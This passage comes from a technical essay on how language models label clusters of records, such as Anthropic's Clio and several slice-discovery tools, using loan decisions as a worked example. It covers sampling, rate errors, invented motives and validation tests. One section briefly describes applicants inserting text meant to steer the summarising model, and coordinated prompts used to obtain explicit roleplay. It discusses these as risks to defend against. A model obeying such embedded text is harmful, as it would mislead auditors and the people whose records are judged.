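| Be specific, as in the sample names supplied | Makes it easier for a reader to act on the name | Encourages detail that the sample may not support |
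| Assume neither good nor bad faith | Stops the model from guessing at motives | Discourages words such as "fraudulent" for incomes that don't match |
| Describe harmful or sensitive topics plainly | Prevents euphemisms that would hide misuse | Matters less for loans, but could matter for content moderation |
| Follow extra naming rules for the chosen facet | Gives all names the same grammatical form | Makes a long list of clusters easier to scan |

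The most important instruction for an audit is that the name should describe what most statements share, "rather than reflecting only one or two" members. That is sensible for a map of what people ask an AI assistant, and reviewers judged nearly all of Clio's titles accurate. But in the lender's case, a model that receives two misread statements among 50 applications and omits them from the name has followed the prompt correctly.

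Clio's prompt also gives the model no option to report that the summaries have nothing in common, so the model has to name even a cluster made up mostly of summaries that fit nowhere else.

Clio used a temperature of 1 for this step. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are, and at 1 the same prompt can produce different names on different runs. A lender that relabels its clusters each month could get new names even if the applications have not changed.

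### What labelling costs

Tamkin and colleagues roughly estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, including $3.75 for labelling. Extracting the facets accounted for $45.00 because a model had to process every conversation, while labelling took only one call for each of 1,000 clusters.

The labelling cost estimate looks too low for the procedure described. It allows about 1,000 input tokens (words or parts of words) per call, but each call contains 100 summaries, which the same estimate assumes are 100 tokens each, for a total of 10,000. At the stated price of $3 per million input tokens, labelling would then cost $30.75 and the whole run $75.81. Many two-sentence summaries are shorter than 100 tokens, so the true cost may lie between the original estimate and this higher one.

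For a lender with 100 clusters, one round of labelling would cost about $3 at the higher estimate, and ten rounds with fresh samples would cost about $31.

### Counts and rates from the whole cluster

A model can't determine the cluster's exact decline rate from a sample, even if it counts perfectly. The cluster's rate is 62%, but in about 95% of random samples of 50, the sample's decline rate would be between 50% and 74%. The lender's database can return the exact figure almost instantly. The same goes for average income, the share of self-employed applicants and any other number in the description. The lender should compute these over all 1,000 members and, for comparison, over the other 99,000 applications, then pass the results to the model.

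A prompt can also include terms chosen by counting words across the whole cluster. Murray and colleagues asked the model to name each cluster from the 12 terms that best distinguished it, its three most common journals, and the titles of its three most prominent papers. They then removed items from the prompt and measured the cosine similarity between embeddings of the new names and the originals. The average similarity was 0.95 to 0.96, depending on the field, with the terms alone, and about 0.92 with the titles alone. The terms apparently provided most of the information, although cosine similarity measures only how much the names changed, not whether they got worse. Telling the model to act as a librarian made little difference.

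*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) relies on counts even more heavily and uses no embeddings. A language model writes a short summary and a few keywords for every document. Software counts the keywords across the collection, and a model proposes topics from the most common ones and their frequencies. Another model call then assigns each document to a topic, or to none if none fits. Because the model processes every document, none can be missed through an unlucky sample, but a rare keyword can still fall below the cut-off for the list. A term that appears in 40 of 100,000 applications, for example, would probably never reach the model that proposes the topics.

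Keywords also lose their context. In a demonstration by DataRobot, a machine-learning software company, ChatGPT named seven clusters of hospital records from lists of keywords and two averages. One list contained "inertia", "uterine", "nontoxic" and "carcinoma", and the model's description included "nontoxic carcinoma" and "hormonal inertia". The original records probably referred to uterine inertia, a complication of labour, and to nontoxic goitre. Including a few complete records alongside the keywords might have prevented these mistaken combinations.

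The same demonstration shows that a model may not use the numbers it receives. Patients in one cluster stayed in hospital for an average of 8.4 days, compared with 3.0 to 4.7 days in the other six. The model named that cluster "Vascular and Neurological Disorders" and left the length of stay out of its description. This is a single example with an older model, but printing important numbers next to the description is safer for the lender than relying on the model to mention them.

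### LangLasso

Buchmüller and colleagues offer the most direct comparison of samples and computed statistics for records with many fields. Their tool, LangLasso, plots each record as a point on a two-dimensional map. The user draws a loop around some of the points, and GPT-5-mini explains how they differ from the rest. The prompt includes a description of the dataset and asks for a short summary with three to five bullet points, in under 200 words. Buchmüller and colleagues tried three ways of supplying the data:

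- **Statistics.** For numerical fields, the model received figures such as the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation. For categories, it received counts. Each field also came with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.
- **A subsample.** The model received the raw rows for 20% of the selected records and 20% of the others.
- **All the data.** The model received every row.

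They tested these on four public datasets covering penguins, bank customers, foods and shoppers, with between 333 and 11,162 records each. The bank data, which records which customers took out a deposit after a marketing campaign, is the closest to lending. When given statistics, the model noticed that customers without a housing loan took out a deposit more often than customers with one (57% compared with 36.6%). It also gave exact average balances, €1,804 for those who took out a deposit and €1,280 for those who didn't. When given the subsample, it missed the housing-loan pattern and mostly used phrases such as "more often".

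In a separate test on a hand-selected cluster of bank customers, the subsample led the model to leave out account balance in one of three trials, although balance clearly distinguished the cluster. The model also gave −1 as the number of days since the bank's previous contact, when the mean was 0.36. The mean isn't very informative either, because −1 is this dataset's code for customers the bank had never contacted. A lender should remove such codes before computing averages.

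Supplying all the data gave more readable but less precise descriptions, and it exceeded the model's input limit on two of the four datasets. Buchmüller and colleagues conclude that statistics are the most reliable choice. That seems right for numbers, but the evidence is fairly limited. They judged the descriptions qualitatively, partly against the same statistics the model had received, which favours that approach. They ran no user study and didn't test a combination of statistics and raw rows.

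Statistics for one field at a time can also hide subgroups. One penguin cluster contained several species, and none of the three approaches identified the mixture. The lender's cluster has the same problem. If the extracted income is 3,200 for 960 applicants and 320 for the 40 whose incomes were misread, the mean is about 3,085, only 3.6% lower than it should be. The minimum of 320 is a much better clue, and a few raw records from the bottom of the range would be even more useful.

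### Which fields to pass

A decision record can have hundreds of fields, and the model is more likely to miss the important ones in a long table. One option is to rank the fields by how much they differ between the cluster and the other applications, and give the model the top ten or so. If 4% of the cluster and 0.5% of other applications have foreign-language documents, the share is eight times as high in the cluster, but the gap is only 3.5 percentage points and would rank low. The lender could therefore rank by ratio as well as by gap, and always include fields that often reveal technical faults, such as document language, upload channel and model version.

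The decision is the hardest field to handle. Suppose the prompt states that the lender declined 62% of the cluster and 30% of other applications, and the sample includes many self-employed people with bank statements. A model could easily write "declined because bank statements did not prove a stable income", but a difference in rates doesn't establish that cause. Buchmüller and colleagues restrict their prompts to observed attributes and discourage speculation, but they didn't measure how often models still add unsupported explanations for outcomes.

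Leaving the decision out of the labelling call is probably safest. The model describes the applications, and software prints the decline rate beside the description. Stored decline reasons should stay out too, because they reveal the decision and may be wrong when the document reader has failed. The lender can report them as counts, labelled as the reasons the pipeline recorded.

The drawback is that the description can't show how the declined members differ from the approved ones. Software can find some of the differences by computing the decline rate for each value of each field within the cluster. Suppose the lender declined 38 of the 40 applicants with foreign statements (95%) and 582 of the other 960 (61%). Foreign statements clearly deserve attention, but they don't explain most of the cluster's declines, since the rate is 61% even without them. A language model given only the overall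 rate of 62% could not have worked out either point.

### A prompt for the lending cluster

The following outline combines these choices. The lender would supply four things:

1. A statement that software grouped these loan applications by similarity and that the group may have no meaningful theme.
2. Fifty random members and ten more from the extremes of the main numerical fields, marked as such. Each has a record number, and the decision and decline reasons are missing.
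3. Fifty similar applications from outside the cluster, ten from each of the five nearest clusters.
4. A table of counts, shares, minimums, medians and maximums, computed over all 1,000 members and over the other 99,000 applications.

It would then give the model these instructions:

1. **Evidence.** List the properties that most of the random members share and most of the outside applications lack. For each one, give the numbers of five supporting records and any relevant row of the table.
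2. **Description.** Using only those properties, write a two-sentence summary and a name of at most ten words. Take every figure from the table.
3. **Exceptions.** List the members that don't fit the summary. Also list anything unusual, even if it appears in only one record.
4. **Limits.** Don't explain why the lender made any decision, and don't guess at an applicant's motives.
5. **No common theme.** If no property meets the first instruction, answer "no common theme" and write no name.

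Asking for evidence has a precedent in *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (2026), in which a model describes clusters of academic papers and returns supporting references with each description. In one version, the model selects the most relevant papers in each cluster and writes the description from those alone. It may select the papers that are easiest to summarise, which would bring back the bias of sampling near the centroid. The lender instead keeps all the members in the prompt and asks for exceptions separately. Software can confirm that the record numbers exist, but a person still has to open some of the records to check whether they support the claim.

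The model needs the option to answer "no common theme", because if it must supply a name, it will usually supply one even when the applications have nothing in common. A lender can test this by sending 60 applications drawn at random from the whole month instead of a cluster's members, with a table computed over 1,000 random applications. If the model still returns a confident name, its other names deserve less trust.

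The model is most likely to report the 40 misread applications when it is asked for exceptions. At least one of them appears in 87% of random samples of 50, and the ten extra records raise that chance further. The model can detect the error only if the record includes text from the statement as well as the extracted income. If the lender stored only the figure 320, the application will look like that of someone with a very low income.

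## How cluster descriptions mislead

Fresh samples, exact statistics and a careful prompt make a language model less likely to write something false about a cluster, but readers can still draw false conclusions from what it writes. Tamkin and colleagues list possible errors at every stage of Clio, including labels that are too broad, don't fit every member of the cluster, or overemphasise one topic. They treat Clio's output as leads and call for further validation before anyone bases a decision on it.

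The most damaging mistake for a decision pipeline is probably missing from their list, and it can happen even when the description and the decline rate beside it are both accurate.

### The rate error

Suppose the lender's staff see the description "self-employed applicants who documented income with bank statements" next to a decline rate of 62%. That is the rate for the cluster's 1,000 members, and the description may also fit many applications in other clusters. But most of the staff would conclude that the lender declines 62% of all self-employed applicants who send bank statements.

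Say the description fits 900 of the members and 3,000 of the other 99,000 applications. The lender declined 62% of the 900 and 30% of the 3,000. The rate for everyone who fits the description is then

(900 × 0.62 + 3,000 × 0.30) / 3,900 = 1,458 / 3,900 ≈ 37%

A reader who assumed a 62% decline rate would expect 2,418 declines among these 3,900 people, which is 960 too many. The lender does decline them more often than other applicants, but the difference is about 7 percentage points, rather than the 32 that a 62% rate would imply.

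The size of the error depends on how many outsiders fit:

| Other applications that fit the description | Decline rate for everyone who fits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62% |
| 300 | 54% |
| 900 | 46% |
| 3,000 | 37% |
| 9,000 | 33% |

The description fits 90% of the cluster's members in every row, so checking it only against members can't reveal the problem. The problem can arise even if the description fits only a small fraction of the applications outside the cluster. The true rate stays within five percentage points of 62% only if the description fits at most 166 of the other 99,000 applications, or about 0.17%.

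The error can also make a problem look smaller. If the lender had declined 30% of the 900 members and 62% of the 3,000 outsiders, the decline rate for everyone who fits the description would be about 55%, but the cluster's 30% would look ordinary.

A cluster can be narrower than its description, so other applications that fit the description can have a different decline rate. For example, a lender might find a high decline rate in a cluster that the model describes as applications from self-employed people. Perhaps most of these applicants started their businesses in the past year, and the model didn't mention it. The high rate would then apply to new businesses, not to self-employed people in general. The lender may also have noticed this cluster only because its rate was the highest of many, in which case some of the difference could be due to chance.

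Clustering on decisions or errors can create the difference by itself. If the lender declines 30% of the 3,900 applicants, or 1,170 people, an algorithm that favours groups with many declines could put 558 of them in a cluster with 342 approved applicants. The decline rate would then be 62% inside the cluster and about 20% among the 3,000 people outside it, even though the lender treats the whole group exactly like everyone else.

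Tamkin and colleagues come close to this point in a footnote, warning that several Clio clusters may describe the same behaviour, so other clusters similar to those in their language comparison could have a different mix of languages. The same caution applies to their safety figures. They report that Anthropic's classifiers flagged 31% of conversations in a cluster titled "engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes", which isn't necessarily the flag rate for all such roleplay.

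### The Johnson study

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people reach correct conclusions from groups of this kind. The study used a model that detects objects in photographs and focused on five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, it included four slices from Domino, four from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and four random sets of the model's errors as a baseline, for a total of 60 groups.

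Fifteen computer science students each studied 12 slices. For each slice, a student saw up to 20 photographs with the model's errors marked, described a group on which the model seemed to do badly, and selected the photographs that matched the description. The study produced 180 descriptions, three per slice.

Johnson and colleagues then searched the wider set of photographs of each object for ones that fit the description. Software ranked the candidates, and the researchers checked them by hand and kept up to 40. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample of the same object. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 descriptions.

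Only 70 of the 136 (51%) were correct. The share correct was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant.

Johnson and colleagues found no significant relationship between how many of a slice's photographs a description matched and whether the description was correct. Among Domino and PlaneSpot descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions from those methods.

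Johnson and colleagues suggest the rate error as an explanation, but they didn't measure how often it was the cause. Methods designed to find errors may return an unusually error-prone sample of a larger group, and people then describe the larger group.

The exact percentages depend on how the researchers found matching photographs. The model detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs in the comparison sample, but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. In a small trial with five descriptions, the model's accuracy on matching photographs fell from 47% to 30% when the researchers used a different search method. The main findings still held under every search method they tried.

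The study also involved photographs, students and descriptions written by people, rather than loan applications and language models. The arithmetic behind the rate error doesn't depend on who writes the description, but the 51% pass rate may not hold for a lender's descriptions.

### Measuring everyone who fits

The direct remedy is to find every record that fits the description and calculate the rate from those. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) cites the Johnson study as a reason to do this. Its tool, SemSlicer, turns a phrase such as "Muslim" into a yes/no question and has a language model answer it for every text in a dataset. It can also add a few example answers from a stronger model.

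Researchers tested SemSlicer on four datasets with 26 known groups, such as comments about disabled people or reviews of electronics. The models under test did significantly worse than average on seven of these groups. Using SemSlicer's version of the groups, the researchers found all seven and wrongly flagged one other.

The texts that SemSlicer selected for a group often differed from those labeled as belonging to it in the datasets. In one test, the tool's fully automated setup had an average F1 score of 71.6 out of 100. F1 combines the share of selected texts that belong to the group with the share of the group that the tool finds. Some of the disagreement came from the datasets' labels. When Yang and colleagues inspected 40 texts that SemSlicer had apparently selected by mistake, they judged that 24 did belong, such as comments that mentioned "scripture" without naming Christianity.

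Labelling errors matter more when the group is a small part of the data. Suppose the lender's model finds all 3,900 matching applications but also wrongly labels 2% of the other 96,100 as matching. Adding those 1,922 applications, which have a decline rate of about 30%, would lower the group's measured decline rate from 37% to 35%. With a higher error rate, a real difference between the group and the other applications could almost disappear.

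Yang and colleagues estimate that the automated setup costs about $1.70 per group for 6,000 comments. For 100,000 applications of similar length, that would be roughly $28 per description, or $2,800 for 100 clusters. A lender could instead check only the cluster's members and a random sample of 2,000 outsiders. About 60 of the outsiders should fit the description, enough to estimate the overall rate to within roughly nine percentage points. That estimate is imprecise but would easily distinguish 37% from 62%.

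Other methods avoid the rate error by choosing the words first. *PRIME* (2023) starts with readable tags for each image, then measures the model on images with particular tag combinations. The resulting rate covers every image with those tags, but the method misses any problem that no tag describes. *GH-ESD* treats a description as a hypothesis and tests whether errors become more common the better a case fits it. In the lender's example, the decline rate would rise only from 30% among applications that don't fit the description to 37% among those that do.

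Some slice discovery work still favors coherent groups. *CB-SLICE* ranks its slices by how consistently the model makes the same mistake and how close together the members are. Yu and colleagues want slices to be as coherent as possible so that people can interpret them. Johnson and colleagues measured coherence differently, by counting matching photographs, so their result doesn't refute either approach. But neither consistent mistakes nor coherence indicates how a model performs on similar cases outside the slice.

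### Names too broad to act on

A broad name makes the rate error worse because more outsiders fit it. If the lender's cluster were named "applicants who documented their income", almost every applicant would fit, and the rate among them would be close to 30%. Staff also couldn't tell from the name what to investigate.

Reviewers judged 96% of Clio's cluster titles accurate for conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. They most often rejected a title for being too generic about the type of harm. In a separate test on artificial conversations, Clio put many questions about geopolitics into a category called "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Tamkin and colleagues call this technically correct, but someone looking for political content would probably skip that category.

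Specialised data may increase the risk of misleading descriptions. *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of exploring document collections in a study with 120 participants. TopicGPT produced only four topics for a collection of 2,000 invented science-fiction summaries built around 16 themes. With two other language models it produced 33 and 21, so the result depended heavily on the model. These findings may not apply to current cluster descriptions, because the models are older and TopicGPT proposes its own topics instead of naming existing clusters.

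A description can also give accurate details but omit more important ones. Buchmüller and colleagues report that a model described one group of shoppers as "parents with teenagers and higher spending", which was true but left out that they spent about twice as much on wine as the other shoppers (471 compared with 227). A lender's model might similarly describe a group of applicants as self-employed but leave out that they all used the same upload channel.

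Contrastive examples help, and so does letting people revise the names. Li and colleagues built a tool in which people approve, change or reject topics that a language model suggests. On summaries of US bills, its groups matched the reference categories better than TopicGPT's, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Users had to label only about 50 documents. On the science-fiction stories, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.14 to 0.18.

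People may need to see some matching records before they know which name they want. A researcher who tried SemSlicer first asked for texts about "gender" and received many that merely contained gendered pronouns. The researcher was interested in power imbalances, and most of the texts were relevant after Yang and colleagues changed the question. Similarly, staff at a lender could reject the name "income problems" only after noticing that it covers both low incomes and unreadable documents.

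### A majority that hides a minority

A description that fits most of a cluster's members can leave out the ones that matter most, as with the lender's 40 misread applications. The cluster's decline rate can also hide differences between groups of members. For example, half of a cluster's 1,000 members might have applied through a broker and half online. If the lender declined 470 of the broker applications (94%) and 150 of the online ones (30%), the cluster's decline rate would be 62%, which is far from the rate for either half. If the description mentions only self-employment and bank statements, staff may spend weeks reviewing the income rules when the problem lies with brokers.

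Vague wording in a description can sometimes indicate that a cluster is mixed. When Buchmüller and colleagues gave the model statistics for the mixed penguin cluster, its description didn't identify the mixture but included the phrase "broad variability". A lender could treat such phrases as a reason to split the cluster or look at it more closely.

Calculating the decline rate for each value of every stored field would expose the brokers more reliably, if the lender records how each application arrived. It would also produce a long list of differences, some due to chance. If the relevant property appears only in free text, someone still has to notice it.

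The absence of a description is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Tamkin and colleagues likewise say that Clio can't prove that a pattern doesn't exist and isn't suited to finding rare behaviour.

### A tidy name for a group with no theme

Clustering algorithms can group records that have little in common, and a language model can usually find a phrase to cover them. *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (Islam, 2026) gives an example from posts about veganism, where one cluster included advice on folic acid for pregnant women, an insult aimed at people who eat animal products, and an argument between activists. The name "Discussion of vegan diets and animal products" would sound reasonable but hide how unrelated the posts are.

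Islam's remedy is a second check. After summarising the five texts nearest the cluster's centroid, a language model checks whether those texts support the summary. If they don't, the software discards the cluster.

This check catches a cluster whose central texts differ from one another, but it uses the same five texts as the summary. Suppose 300 of a cluster's 1,000 applications are very similar and lie near the centroid, while the other 700 have nothing in common. The five central applications would all support the summary, so the cluster would pass. Islam got similar results with three and seven texts, which suggests that the number of texts matters little but doesn't show whether the summary fits members far from the centre. A lender should run this check on randomly chosen members that the model didn't use for its summary.

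Discarding a cluster because nobody can name what its members share is also risky in an audit. If the lender declined 90% of the cluster's members, staff need to know that. The lender could label the cluster "no common theme" and keep the count, the decline rate and a link to the records.

Comparing a cluster's members with other records can show that its name doesn't distinguish them. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) compares images from each slice with images from the rest of the data. If a proposed theme is just as common in the comparison set, it doesn't explain why the records are together. Naming random groups as a control serves a similar purpose.

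Bad descriptions are easier to notice when they are garbled. *HiBug2* cites automatic descriptions of image slices such as "a photo of setup by banana". Few people would act on that, but a fluent sentence from a newer model could make an equally meaningless group seem coherent.

### Invented motives and causes

The model may give a cause for a pattern when the records only show that the pattern exists. Suppose each of the 40 misread applications contains the applicant's stated income, 3,200, and the income extracted by the document reader, 320. A language model could easily describe them as "applicants who overstated their income". This would wrongly imply that the applicants were dishonest, when the software had misread their documents.

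Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio can't determine users' intent, since users may hide the real purpose of their requests. Similarly, a loan application can show that two incomes differ but usually can't show why they differ.

Models can also add claims that have no support in the data. When Buchmüller and colleagues gave a model sampled rows about shoppers, it occasionally mentioned unsupported themes, such as a greater willingness to accept promotions. They also cite research in which models infer people's psychological dispositions from social media posts. In a lending audit, such inferences would be speculation about applicants.

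The lender can reduce the problem by limiting descriptions to observable facts, such as "stated income differs from extracted income". A reader may still suspect fraud, so the description should link to some of the original documents.

A cluster description can't establish that a proposed cause is real, so the cause needs its own test. The lender could correct the 40 misread incomes and run the applications through the pipeline again. If the pipeline declined 38 of the applications before the correction and declines 12 afterwards, the misreading changed the decision in at least 26 cases.

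### Mistakes inherited from summaries

Systems like Clio label clusters from short summaries of individual records, so mistakes in the summaries carry over to the labels. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the summarising model can invent details and misinterpret slang or sarcasm. They checked 200 summaries by hand and found that 93% of those from ordinary conversations and 98% of those from flagged conversations were accurate.

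Most of the failures involved long conversations on several topics. The model left out some of the user's requests and usually kept the more harmful ones, if there were any. Similarly, a summary of a long loan application might mention a missed payment but omit ten years of steady income.

Random mistakes in summaries probably have little effect on a cluster's description. At an error rate of 7%, a cluster of 1,000 would contain 70 faulty summaries, and the labelling model would receive three or four in a sample of 50. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. Suppose the summariser describes seasonal workers who are between contracts as simply "unemployed". Their applications would end up near those of people without any work, and the labelling model would receive summaries that all describe the applicants as unemployed.

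More samples wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every sample would contain it. Contrastive examples wouldn't help either, since they come from the same summariser. The lender has to compare some summaries with the original records. If a tenth of a cluster's summaries contain the mistake, a random check of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one. The reviewer may need to know about seasonal work to recognise the mistake.

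### Different wording on repeated runs

The same cluster can receive different descriptions, and small changes in wording can change which applications fit. Suppose one run names the cluster "sole traders with bank statements" and another names it "applicants with irregular income and bank statements". Both names fit the cluster's 900 members, but the first also fits 500 applications outside the cluster, and the second fits 6,000. If the lender declined 30% of the outside applications in each case, the decline rate among all applications that fit would be 51% under the first name and 34% under the second, even though the applications and decisions are the same.

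Yang and colleagues saw a related effect when a language model wrote SemSlicer's yes/no questions. They repeated the process five times for seven groups, and the F1 score for a single group varied by up to 14 points out of 100. The average over the seven groups varied by no more than 3.5 points, so an average can look stable when the scores for individual groups aren't.

Cluster descriptions also depend on which model writes them. Murray and colleagues found that older, simpler models and newer, larger ones gave clusters of scientific papers names with somewhat different meanings. A lender that upgrades its labelling model could therefore mistake a change in wording for a change in its applicants.

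People also describe the same cluster inconsistently. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, all three students gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and for 30% all three descriptions were different. Disagreement between runs of a model can therefore be useful, since it may mean that the cluster supports more than one interpretation.

The lender can save a description together with the model version and prompt, and keep using it until the cluster's membership changes noticeably. It should also save the exact question it uses to decide which applications fit the description. Reusing both makes monthly figures comparable, but it won't correct a description that was wrong at the start.

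### Text written to steer the summary

Some text in a decision record comes from people with an interest in the outcome. Loan applicants explain their circumstances, claimants describe accidents, and users write the posts that a moderation system evaluates. Any of them could include wording meant to influence the language model that summarises the record. The model might follow that wording as an instruction or treat a misleading account as fact.

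One such record should have little effect on a description based on 50 members. The risk grows if many people submit similar text, because their records are likely to land in the same cluster and could make up most of the sample. Tamkin and colleagues found large clusters of similar text in Clio, including one in which many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to obtain sexually explicit roleplay. Those users wanted to influence the assistant rather than Clio's summaries, but the case shows that people do submit coordinated text.

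The lender can tell the model to treat everything in a record as material to describe, and can mark which passages the applicant wrote. Neither step guarantees that the model will ignore an instruction in the record. It is safer to calculate counts and decline rates from fields that applicants can't edit, and to have a person read the originals when many records contain nearly identical text. These measures protect the figures better than they protect the model's descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial actions could let harmful behaviour escape Clio, which is another reason not to take a harmless description as proof that a cluster is harmless.

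## Testing a description against the cluster

The records often contain evidence of these mistakes. A lender can look for it by comparing a description with applications that the language model wasn't given when writing the description. Researchers have made such comparisons in several ways, and their headline figures range from 36% to 99%, largely because they measured different things.

### Four measures

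The basic check is a membership test, in which a person or a model uses only the description to decide whether a record belongs to the cluster. In the lender's example, the description "self-employed applicants who documented income with bank statements" fits 900 of the cluster's 1,000 members and 3,000 of the other 99,000 applications.

| Measure | Definition | The lender's description |
|---|---|---|
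| Recall | Share of the cluster's members that fit the description | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
| Precision | Share of all records fitting the description that belong to the cluster | 900 / 3,900 ≈ 23% |
| Faithfulness | Degree to which what the description says is true of the members | 95%, on the assumption below |
| Specificity | Degree to which the description fits members better than similar non-members | 20 points, on the assumption below |

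Recall and precision follow directly from the counts. Faithfulness depends on how much of the description each member supports. This description has two details, self-employment and bank statements. If each of the 100 members that don't fit it supports one of the two details, the average member supports 95% of the description.

Specificity depends on which non-members are used for comparison. A description that fits 90% of a cluster's members and only 3% of all non-members may still fit 700 of the 1,000 non-members nearest to the cluster. The share it fits would then be only 20 percentage points higher among members than among their closest neighbours.

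High precision is hard to reach for a small cluster. To raise precision from 23% to 90% at the same recall, the description would have to fit at most 100 of the 99,000 items outside the cluster, or about 0.1%. Low precision also makes the rate error possible.

A description can easily score well on any one of these measures alone. "Loan applicants" fits every member, so its recall and faithfulness are 100%, but its precision is 1% and its specificity is zero. A description copied from a single application would have 100% precision but only 0.1% recall.

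### Human review of Clio's titles

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's cluster titles by hand, checking 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters, about 32 per cluster. A hundred of the clusters came from randomly chosen conversations and 83 from conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. The reviewers judged whether each title reflected the cluster's contents and counted the conversations that didn't belong.

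The acceptance rate for Clio's cluster titles was 99% for random conversations and 96% for flagged ones. That is about one rejected title in the first group and three in the second, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Titles for the broader categories into which Clio groups its clusters did about as well, at 95% for random conversations and 99% for flagged ones.

On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. Many of these almost fit. For example, a cluster about analysing business case studies might include a request to analyse a stock.

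If "belongs" means "fits the title", the 3% figure implies a recall of about 97%. The review didn't measure precision, because nobody searched the other clusters for conversations that fitted the same title. The lender's description would probably pass such a review, even though 77% of the applicants it fits are in other clusters. Reviewers rejected some titles as too generic, but they had to spot them by eye.

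The reviewers also knew which conversations belonged to the cluster. A stricter test would mix those conversations with similar ones from outside the cluster, hide which are which, and have reviewers sort them using only the cluster's title.

### Reconstructing known topics

Real conversations don't come with correct topic labels, so Tamkin and colleagues also made artificial conversations. They chose 20 broad categories, such as financial planning and theological questions, and had Claude write subcategories, opening requests and full conversations in 15 languages. This produced 19,476 ordinary conversations. Another 19,488 covered 18 concerning topics, such as illegal drug manufacturing.

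Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without access to the categories. It then assigned each cluster to a category from the list. It put 94% of the ordinary conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. For the concerning conversations, its accuracy was 84%. Accuracy on the ordinary set ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

Tamkin and colleagues give three likely reasons for the lower figure. Claude tends to be evasive about concerning material, which affected both its analysis and the quality of the conversations it wrote. Some categories overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices.

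This test covers the whole process, so it can catch errors that build up from one step to the next. But a description can lose most of its detail and still pass. A cluster named "questions about investments" would be assigned to financial planning whether the questions were about comparing index funds or recovering money from a fraudulent broker. For the lender, an equivalent test would show that Clio can tell car loans from home improvement loans, a distinction the application form already records.

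### Choosing the right label

A finer test is to give a judge one record and all the descriptions, and see whether it picks the right description. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* includes such a test for its 64 clusters of text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a title and description for each cluster. A model then received the full list and a text not used in the labelling, and had to choose exactly one cluster. It was right 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing.

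The descriptions account for only part of the 44% error rate. If two clusters split a continuous range of similar texts, the judge may be unsure about texts near the boundary even when both descriptions are perfect. A low score therefore shows that the descriptions and the clusters don't match well, but not which of them to change.

Descriptions can also score well despite low precision. One of the 3,000 outsiders who match the lender's more general description might be a self-employed builder in a cluster named "builders who sent bank statements". The judge would correctly pick that name over the general one. If this happened every time, the descriptions would score 100%, even though the general one would still fit 3,000 people outside its cluster. The test indicates whether staff can sort records into the right clusters, but not who else a description covers.

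Murray and colleagues used an easier version of this test for scientific papers. An annotator saw the titles of a cluster's three most prominent papers and its three most common journals, then picked the cluster's label from four options. The other three were labels of randomly chosen clusters in the same field. The annotators did this for 50 clusters in each of four fields, once with labels written by a language model and once with lists of 12 keywords as labels.

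| Field | Correct with model-written names | Correct with keyword lists |
|---|---|---|
| Plant biology | 78% | 70% |
| Oncology | 82% | 90% |
| Artificial intelligence | 90% | 92% |
| Psychology | 82% | 94% |

Overall, the annotators were right for 83% of the names and 86.5% of the keyword lists, compared with 25% for guessing. The names were easier to read but no better for identifying a cluster. The largest gap, in psychology, was six clusters out of 50, and much of it could be due to chance.

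Word matching may account for part of the keyword lists' score. Annotators reported looking for terms that appeared in both the list and the paper titles, such as "abscisic", from the name of a plant hormone, without necessarily understanding the topic. They also said that choosing from the keyword lists took longer, though nobody timed them.

The quiz is easy to pass for two reasons. Random alternatives are usually far from the right answer, so a vague name can still be the best of the four. The language model was also given the displayed titles and journals when it wrote the names, so a name could match them well and be wrong about the rest of the cluster. The lender could fix both problems by showing reviewers fresh applications and using the descriptions of the four nearest clusters as alternatives.

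The researchers did the annotation themselves. Two of them took the plant biology quiz for the model-written names and agreed on 38 of the 50 answers. With that much disagreement, a difference of a few points between two labelling methods means little.

### Random clusters as a control

A test score is hard to interpret without knowing what a meaningless cluster would score. Miller and Alexander built this comparison into their study of 38,639 Twitter biographies. They used three clustering methods to produce ten clusters each, and assembled ten more at random. Thirty-nine people recruited online saw each cluster's ten most frequent words and 20 of its biographies. Participants named each cluster, or wrote "None" if they couldn't, and rated on a five-point scale how well the material fitted together.

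The reviewers rated the top words of random clusters about as highly as those of real clusters. The difference between the best clustering method and the random clusters was clearer when they rated the biographies themselves or their confidence in the cluster's name.

ChatGPT named the same clusters 39 times, to match the number of reviewers. Its names were fairly consistent from run to run, even for the random clusters. That consistency isn't necessarily a mistake, because all the biographies came from accounts that had mentioned Donald Trump during two days in September 2020, and a name like "political opinions" would be true of almost any group of them. ChatGPT's names for the random clusters did tend to resemble one another, which is a useful warning sign.

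Miller and Alexander separated real clusters from random ones more sharply by counting the words that were much more frequent in a cluster than in the whole collection. Clusters from the best method had many such words, and random clusters had few or none.

The lender could likewise have the model describe a random group of 1,000 applications and run the same tests on that description. Suppose the model writes "applicants with regular income seeking personal loans", which fits 95% of the group and 95% of everyone else. Its recall is 95%, higher than the 90% for the lender's real cluster. Only its precision of 1% and specificity of zero show that the description is useless. If a random group passes a test as easily as the real clusters do, the test isn't measuring what the lender needs.

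### Similarity between a description and the centroid

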